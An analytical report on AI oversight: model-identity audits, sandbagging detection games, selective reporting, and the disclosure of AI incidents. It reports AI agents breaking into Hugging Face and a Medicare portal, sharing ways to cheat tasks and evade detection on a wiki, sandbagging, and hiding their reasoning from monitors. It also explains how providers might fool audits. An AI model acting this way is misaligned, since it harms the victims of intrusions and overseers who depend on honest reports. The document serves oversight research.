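On 5 April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score, which put Meta in second place, belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. Users who downloaded the public version soon noticed that it answered differently from the one on LMArena. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should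 have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The public version later ranked around 32nd.

Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants, and that this one, optimised for chat, also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed reports of uneven quality to hosting services that were still adjusting their software. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". Since Meta had disclosed the experimental version, this was probably closer to misleading presentation than to concealment.

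The most direct way to check that the deployed model is the one that was tested is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one number. The evaluator records the hash during the test, and the company later shows that the deployed model has the same one. However, an outsider has to trust whoever computes the hash, and a match does not rule out new instructions, tools or safeguards around the weights. Evaluators without access to the weights can only compare how the tested and deployed models behave.

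### Comparing a live service with a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. They were concerned that companies renting out access to Meta's openly available models might quietly run a cheaper, compressed version. The same method would let an auditor test whether Larkfield's live service runs the model it submitted for evaluation.

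The auditor first chooses 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model, ideally one she runs herself. She then collects ten answers to each from the live service, using the same settings. She needs several answers per prompt because a language model generates text partly at random, so two runs of the same model will differ.

Next she measures how much the answers resemble each other. Gao and colleagues lined up two answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where both had the same token, which is a word or part of a word. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down" match in three positions out of four. The auditor averages this count over pairs of trusted answers (T), over pairs of live answers (L), and over mixed pairs with one answer from each source (C). The distance between the two sets is then:

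T + L − 2C

If one model wrote all the answers, the three averages should be about the same and the distance close to zero. But if T is 14, L is 15 and C is 11, the distance is 14 + 15 − (2 × 11) = 7. It is above zero because answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.

A distance of 7 could still be due to chance. To check, the auditor pools all 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 250, and computes the distance between the groups. Because the split ignores where each answer came from, only chance can produce a distance between them. She repeats this 1,000 times. If the distance is at least 7 in eight of those trials, the p-value is 8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.008, meaning that two copies of the same model would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred tests. The p-value is below the usual thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01, so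 she concludes that the service is running something different.

In simulations with known changes, such as compression or hidden watermarks in the text, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a real difference about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from the models Meta had published, some by as much as a completely different model would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Undisclosed compression or a wrongly set parameter could explain such differences, so the results don't show that anyone meant to deceive customers. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider learned of the results before publication.

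Those results are two years old, and later researchers have found the problem harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, showed that a provider is harder to catch if it substitutes another model for only some requests. They also considered a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model, which is very close to what Volkswagen's software did.

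*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the risk of accusing honest providers of substitution. Honest providers also choose different settings and add their own instructions, so an auditor who compares them all with one reference copy will raise false alarms. The company's method adjusts for this ordinary variation, then counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests and one answer in ten coming from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, but never detected it in one of the others. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to tolerate the same variation, detected none of the substitution in the conditions where the company tried it. However, the company was comparing its own product with a rival's.

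Other work has made repeated checks cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a service gives for the first token of an answer, but many services don't reveal them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text, and its reported cost is a thirtieth of that of the next cheapest such method, so an overseer could afford to run it all the time.

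An auditor can also hide which questions she is asking. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor and provider agree on a large pool of possible questions, and a cryptographic technique lets the auditor collect answers to some of them without the provider learning which. The provider then has to behave well across the whole pool. The pool has to resemble real use, because the provider could still behave differently on other questions. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for checking coding agents, also assumes that a dishonest provider may adapt to the auditor, and it caps the probability of falsely accusing an honest one.

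Every identity test needs a trusted reference for comparison. Anyone can download Llama's weights for this purpose, but only OpenAI and Anthropic hold the weights of their leading models. An external evaluator could save the answers from its pre-release test and later compare them with the public service's answers. That would reveal a change between test and release, but not a stronger model that the company never submitted. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of model access, also warns that passing doesn't prove that a service provides the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

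A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not whether the difference is dangerous. Either a new safety filter or a new ability to design pathogens would change a model's answers. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between services was only moderately related to the gap in their scores on a coding test (an R² of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect fit). After a failure, an overseer should ask what changed and then test the abilities she is worried about.

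### Models that never leave the company

Comparing a developer's services cannot reveal a model that it uses only internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Their employer, Apollo Research, would gain from wider testing requirements, but their argument is persuasive. A company can use its best model to speed up its own research, and it gains an advantage by hiding that model from competitors. They therefore expect the most capable systems to be used inside companies first, and some never to be released.

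If a company's testing policy applies only before a release, it doesn't cover a model used only inside the company. Employees may be using that model with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and with access to the company's own code and computers. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal use, depending on how broadly a regulator or court interpreted the word "deploy". They recommended that companies test models before internal use, restrict who may use them, and share the results with selected officials. California partly addresses this by requiring regular summaries of risk from internal use, though the developer writes the summaries itself.

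In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that the newest models inside Anthropic and OpenAI were far more capable than the public ones, citing more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at the companies. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and that some wanted training to stop. The sources also said that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave false explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

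Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean…* (2026) adds that OpenAI announced on 18 November that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. Neither company has said that it will stop releasing models.

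The employees, who spoke anonymously, complained about danger but did not accuse anyone of hiding models from a regulator. OpenAI had publicly named one of the models it was holding back. Most safety advocates also want companies to hold back dangerous models. But if either company reserves its best models for its own staff, evaluations done only before release will no longer cover the systems that matter most.

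An innocent developer may have dozens of unreleased models, because researchers constantly train experimental ones and abandon most of them. Demanding a full evaluation of each would be unreasonable. Work that the declared models couldn't have done is a better warning sign than the mere existence of unreleased models. Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. An overseer can infer from such announcements that a stronger model exists, even if some of the proofs turn out to be wrong.

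The overseer can ask for a dated list of all models above a stated level of ability, including those in internal use, with the test results for each. She can compare the list with records of what employees actually use, or with how much computing power the company has used. Evaluations should also happen at fixed points during training and before staff get wide access, because if they are only required before release, the company can postpone them indefinitely by delaying the release.

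### Weak tests and models that hold back

A test score gives only a minimum for what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a practice network has failed only with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it. A low score can be innocent, because good elicitation is slow and expensive and the testers may not yet have found the approach that works. An overseer should worry if the report omits the number of attempts, or if the testers gave the model fewer tools than paying customers get. The overseer can check the result by having a second team try harder, preferably with permission to train the model on the task.

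That check becomes more important if the model is sandbagging, whether by itself or because somebody made it do so. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well testers can detect sandbagging. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the experiment as a game between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests. The other three were honest, though two of them had harmless oddities of style that might make them look suspicious. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had prepared them.

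The testers began with a practice game against five easier models. They then faced the harder set in two phases, with more access in the second. They received no feedback on their results between the phases.

| Stage | What the testers could use | Time | Sandbagging models missed | Honest models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game | Answers and prompting | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
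| Final game, first phase | The same, plus the model's internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, second phase | The same, plus training the model | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The testers classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase of the final game, and two in the second. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average.

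Reading the answers and trying different prompts misled the testers most. They said they were confident that only one of the five models was fit for use, and it was one of the two sandbagging models. They also accused an honest model of sandbagging. That model was essentially a copy of the small, trusted model they had for comparison, but its creators had padded it to look larger, so the testers expected more of it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

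Examining the models' internal activity helped somewhat. The testers used probes, simple programs that check for patterns in that activity that tend to accompany deception. The probes gave consistently high readings for the sandbagging model that the testers had trusted. But they also reacted to the harmless oddities, and the testers had too little confidence in the readings to change their minds.

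Permission to train the models helped the testers most. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct example of a task, then tested it again. The scores of the sandbagging model they had previously missed rose sharply, and they identified it. They ran out of time before trying the method on a set of hacking challenges, where the other sandbagging model did poorly. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and that model's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The increase would probably have exposed the model, but it had been underperforming by only about 13 points, so the size of an increase is a poor guide to the amount of sandbagging.

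Training also raised the scores of some honest models, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions. These gains were false alarms for testers trying to catch deceptive models, but they are also evidence that ordinary tests can substantially understate a model's ability without any deception. An overseer can decide how strong the safeguards should be without settling whether the model was sandbagging, because the score after training is the better estimate of what the model can do.

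Taylor and colleagues warn against drawing general error rates from a game with one team of testers and ten models, including the practice set. A model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist training more than these did. All the tests also had clear right answers, which are harder to define for open-ended work such as planning an attack. Training on a correct example requires testers to have one, which may be difficult when the model is better at the task than they are.

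The developer decides whether outsiders may do any of this. An external evaluator such as METR, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, can train a model only if the contract allows it. Without that permission, the evaluator has to rely largely on the methods that misled the testers in the first phase.

### The results left out

A company can test the right model properly and still report a misleading selection of the results. Suppose Larkfield's model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If Larkfield runs ten sets of five attempts, the chance that at least one set contains no success is about 98%. The company could report only that set and truthfully write that the model failed all five attempts.

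A company may have good reasons for leaving results out. The software may have crashed in some runs, or the answers may have contained details that would help somebody build a weapon. An overseer should be more suspicious if a test from earlier reports disappears just as the models were becoming good at it, or if the report gives a score without the number of attempts. She can agree the tests and the number of attempts with the company in advance. Every run can also get a serial number, as the FBI's ordinary documents did. If the company wants to exclude a failed run, it can explain why, and the overseer can check the log.

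Researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities reported later in April 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the LMArena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. They objected that a developer who tries many versions and publishes only the best score makes its models look better than they are. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said it offered pre-release testing to all developers. The researchers could count the variants because Meta had tested them on a public website. Outsiders could not have counted Larkfield's ten sets in this way, because Larkfield would have run them on its own computers.

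## How incidents and misuse are recorded, reported or held back

Larkfield can choose when to test its model, but not when one of its agents will break into a computer system. A break-in may also leave evidence on a customer's or a stranger's computers, but Larkfield still makes most of the decisions that determine whether anyone else hears about it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles possible safety incidents. Staff may learn of one from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and response teams then contain it and look for the cause. The company also decides whether the law requires it to report the incident and whether to disclose it voluntarily. An overseer may hear nothing until OpenAI has made all these decisions, unless the victim or a journalist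 finds the incident first.

### Where an incident can drop out

Some incidents go unrecorded because nobody notices them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, researchers at Anthropic at first took this as proof that their own approach was safer. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies too. Anthropic and its testing partner, the start-up Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet.

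Staff can easily overlook an incident that happens during a test. The log of a hacking test should show an agent attacking computers, so an engineer who skims it has little reason to check whether the computers belonged to somebody else. An overseer should ask about tests explicitly, because a company could otherwise truthfully report no incidents among its customers without mentioning any that happened during tests.

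Staff may also notice an event and decide it needs no report. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began using a German wiki for programmers as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. In late August, outside researchers found more than 15,000 of their edits. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a syndicated Reuters story, cited people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Four people also said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted investigators who wanted to look more widely. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said it had acted in good faith.

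OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, the day after the story appeared. It said in its statement that the industry lacked "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026). Its later explanation was that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*).

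That classification is defensible for edits to a site that anyone may edit, but the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. One outside expert called those attempted hacking, and OpenAI disagreed. Nobody has shown that an overseer had asked about such activity or had a right to know of it, so OpenAI's silence was not clearly concealment. But outsiders could not dispute the classification until they learned of the activity.

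On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, with no timetable for complex cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, as would other complicated cases involving third parties.

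OpenAI has therefore set its tightest deadlines for the cases that are least likely to have a victim. It has a reason to allow more time when there is a victim, because an early announcement might expose a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed. It also intends to publish an initial notice of such cases "as soon as possible", but an overseer would struggle to show that a company had broken such a vague promise.

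The framework came with six reports, which OpenAI said did not cover every case it knew about. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. Nobody could usefully read tens of thousands of notices, so the companies have to choose which cases to publish. An overseer could check their choices by reclassifying a random sample of the unpublished cases.

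Lawyers can further restrict information about incidents. A company that expects lawsuits often has its outside lawyers hire the security experts, so that it can claim legal privilege over what they find. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike, though it later published a detailed technical report. American courts do not always accept such claims. In 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

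Finally, executives can pay the other people who know about an incident to keep quiet, as Uber did in 2016.

### Uber's 2016 breach

In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating Uber's data security because of a breach in 2014. Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had become Uber's chief security officer in 2015, helped to answer the agency's questions and testified to it under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had breached Uber again.

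Two men copied records of about 57 million Uber riders and drivers, including names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They demanded a six-figure payment. In December 2016 Uber paid them $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewarded researchers who found security weaknesses and reported them responsibly. The programme normally paid no more than $10,000.

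The hackers also signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber's staff later identified the hackers and had them sign again under their real names, but left the false statement in.

Calling the payment a bounty made it look to the rest of the company like an ordinary expense, the kind usually paid to a friendly researcher who has helped to fix something. A finance clerk or director who saw it had little reason to ask whether Uber needed to notify 57 million people. According to prosecutors, Sullivan told his team that, to anyone outside the security group, the investigation did not exist, and he never mentioned the breach to the Uber lawyers handling the FTC's inquiry.

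Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and asked about the breach. Prosecutors said that Sullivan edited his team's draft summary to leave out that the hackers had taken a large amount of personal data, and falsely told Khosrowshahi that Uber had identified the hackers before paying them. The new management investigated, disclosed the breach to the FTC and the public that November, and fired Sullivan. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with the US states.

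In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* describes as knowing of a felony and concealing it from the authorities. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

Sullivan's lawyers argued that he had protected customers by getting the hackers to delete the data. They also said he had hidden nothing from his own company, since Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, and a lawyer attached to the security team both knew of the payment. They said the legal department was responsible for deciding whether to notify anyone. This defence has some force, because Kalanick had approved the payment and prosecutors never charged him, but it does not explain the false statement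 in the agreements or the summary that Khosrowshahi received.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the judge should have told the jurors to look for a specific connection, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. He also argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, leaving no felony to conceal. McKeown (2025) upheld the conviction for three appeal judges in *USA v. Sullivan*. An earlier decision of the same court had ruled out the nexus instruction, and neither the bounty label nor the agreements made the hack legal (Courthouse News, *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up*, 2025). The court refused a rehearing in November 2025. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, arguing that two other appeal courts require the nexus instruction (Supreme Court docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v.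 United States*, 2026).

Uber gave its overseer only selected information, and its agreements with the hackers contained a false statement. The obstruction charge depended on the FTC's open inquiry. An AI executive who hid an incident from a federal agency already investigating the company could face the same charge. An executive who hid it from an external evaluator would ordinarily be breaking a contract at most, unless the deception also amounted to something like fraud.

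### Three timelines from OpenAI

Three incidents at OpenAI have reasonably complete public timelines. The last column shows which of the five situations that can look alike from outside most closely matches each incident.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the affected party heard | When the public heard | Closest situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI was the victim | July 2024, from the *New York Times* | Lawful secrecy |
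| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack itself and heard of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Did not know |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister | Did not know, then knew and was late |

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the *New York Times*, they reasoned that no information about customers or partners had been stolen, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

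OpenAI had no evident legal duty to announce the hack, and it did tell its board, so lawful secrecy seems the fairest description. The weak point is OpenAI's judgement about whether the hacker worked for a foreign government. The FBI would have been much better placed to decide that, and OpenAI did not ask it.

The history of the Hugging Face attack goes back to around 26 May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call team advised no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They shut that system down and made some fixes, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident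 response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. While investigating another internal alert, raised on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

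One day from discovery to public notice is fast, and nothing in the timeline suggests that OpenAI was hiding its role when it contacted Hugging Face on the 17th. But its staff had seen parts of the problem three times before the attack without connecting them. In June, staff correctly identified the source of the alert and still let the run continue, which shows how much the "test" label can matter. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

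The company also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a question about the omission. It could be innocent, but an overseer would want those instructions to judge whether the agents had departed from them.

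On 18 June, American time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

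OpenAI's security staff had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of old agent runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day, and its staff found the message the following afternoon. Measured in a single time zone, OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after documenting it. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives a higher figure because it counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

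OpenAI said it spent those weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". He said the company has learned that it is better to notify people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

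OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach until August, and it was then late to notify the victim. Its explanation is plausible for a company that has had to notify more than 100 organisations. But four weeks is a long time to check facts before sending a short warning, especially when the victim could have helped to check them. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI delayed the email to avoid embarrassment. Internal messages about its timing could settle the question, and the Australian taskforce investigating the breach should ask for them.

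Services Australia was also slow. Its staff rated the impact as "low", and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may simply have wanted time to secure the site. But overseers cannot rely on victims to publicise an incident, because victims may be embarrassed by it too.

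Anthropic told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any such incidents on Australian government websites. This is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic has looked for them, since OpenAI could sincerely have given the same answer in July.

### Misuse by customers and when to tell the police

A hacked company may discover the attack in its own records, but when a customer uses a chatbot to plan a crime, the developer may be the only other party with a record of the conversation.

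Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it banned for uses such as propaganda and hacking, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones. These reports mostly describe selected cases, so readers may learn how a company stopped a Russian influence campaign, but not how many similar campaigns it left out or missed. Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans, but this combines trivial and serious violations, so readers can learn little from it about whether the worst cases reached the authorities.

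American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but no general federal law requires them to report a customer who talks about shooting people. They may choose to tell the authorities without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to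 others.

OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. British Columbia has since sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI knew what the user had written but apparently did not know she would act on it, and it seems to have had no legal duty to report her. Unless an overseer had asked about such cases, OpenAI's silence before the shooting reflected a possibly mistaken judgement about danger and privacy rather than concealment.

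The case for a lower threshold for telling the police is that nobody else may see the warning, and a banned user can open another account. But many people write violent stories, or confess frightening thoughts because they want help. Suppose that one in 10,000 users whom the system flags for violent talk would attack someone, and that human reviewers pick out 90% of these dangerous users and wrongly pick out 1% of the others. Of a million flagged users, 100 would be dangerous. The police would hear about 90 of them, along with almost 10,000 harmless people, and might send armed officers to some of the harmless people's homes.

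The real figures could be much better or worse than these invented ones, and outsiders cannot tell which. An overseer would need to know how many accounts the system flagged, how many a person reviewed, how many the company referred to the police, and how many it kept to itself but later linked to violence. Companies could publish all four numbers without identifying anyone.

### Misuse by the developer's own staff

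Employees can misuse a model they are supposed to maintain. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had a hidden instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

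xAI explained itself quickly, but only after users had noticed both changes. It did not publicly name the person responsible for the May change or release the records of who had made and approved it. Outsiders therefore had to take the company's word that the change was unauthorised, since an approved change that went badly would have looked the same to them. An overseer could ask for those records, provided that the person who made the change could not also edit them.

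Publishing the instructions was a useful remedy, because users can now compare them with Grok's behaviour. Publishing them would not help with a model that only employees use. If somebody at Larkfield tampered with an internal model's instructions, or used the model to attack a rival, no customers would see strange answers and complain.

### What the reporting laws would have caught

California, New York and the European Union each have rules about when a developer must report an incident. Under the American laws, a "catastrophic risk" is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is a voluntary guide to meeting a company's duties under the AI Act.

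| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
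| New York RAISE Act | Largely California's categories, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
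| EU Code of Practice | The Act's categories, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply | Voluntary, published July 2025 |

The Medicare intrusion would probably not have triggered any of them. It falls outside the California categories that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer, but the agent is known only to have got around the website's restrictions. If the law had applied, the 15 days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email, counting from the date by which OpenAI had documented the case.

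New York's law would probably not cover the same intrusion if it happened in 2027, for the same reasons. A 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August.

The AI Act's definition does not fit either, because the intrusion caused none of the serious harms it lists. The Code is most likely to cover it, since an agent that breaks into a government website is arguably involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day reporting deadline, counted from 12 August, would have been 17 August. But OpenAI could reply that the agent saw only aggregate statistics and file names, that the website was Australian, and that the model was internal and not on sale in Europe. The wiki episode is even harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that it does not fit cleanly into either the Code's security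 breaches or its serious harms.

The Hugging Face attack is a stronger candidate for mandatory reporting under California's law. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the evaluators in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI might still dispute that this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it did show one, OpenAI had to report the incident by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents as the attackers. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public may never learn whether a developer filed one.

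None of these rules gives the victim a right to hear directly from the developer. Even if the Medicare case had met California's definition, OpenAI could have complied by telling an office in California, and Services Australia might have kept running a vulnerable website. A duty to warn the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission would have fitted this case much better. It would also be easier to apply than a test of catastrophic risk, because the company would only have to find out whose system it was and whether the agent had permission.

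Such a duty could produce many notices, some about trivial events, but a short message to one affected organisation takes little effort, and regulators could reserve full reports for serious cases. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international registry of significant security incidents that would eventually be open to the public.

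OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing old agent activity, so California's maximum fine for one violation would pay for less than two days of that work. An EU fine could be far larger, but the European Commission would first have to learn that a reportable incident had occurred.

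## What reaches the board

When a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, executives voluntarily told the board but did not tell the public or the FBI. Most directors of large companies have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so they rarely learn of an incident unless someone at the company decides to tell them.

### How news travels upwards

Most of what directors know comes from papers that management writes for board meetings. Suppose Larkfield's staff open 300 incident tickets in three months. Team leaders pass 40 of them to the head of safety, who describes five in a report to the chief executive. His office turns the five into one slide for the board that reads "No serious incidents outstanding." Everyone has a good reason to shorten, since directors can't read 300 tickets in an afternoon, but everyone is also choosing which of their own team's failures the next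 person will see. The ticket about the agent that deleted its log lines never reaches the head of safety, because a manager labelled it as a misplaced password.

The board can give the subject to a committee, which has more time and may meet the people who run the tests. But the committee still reads papers from the same managers, and the other directors hear a summary of those papers.

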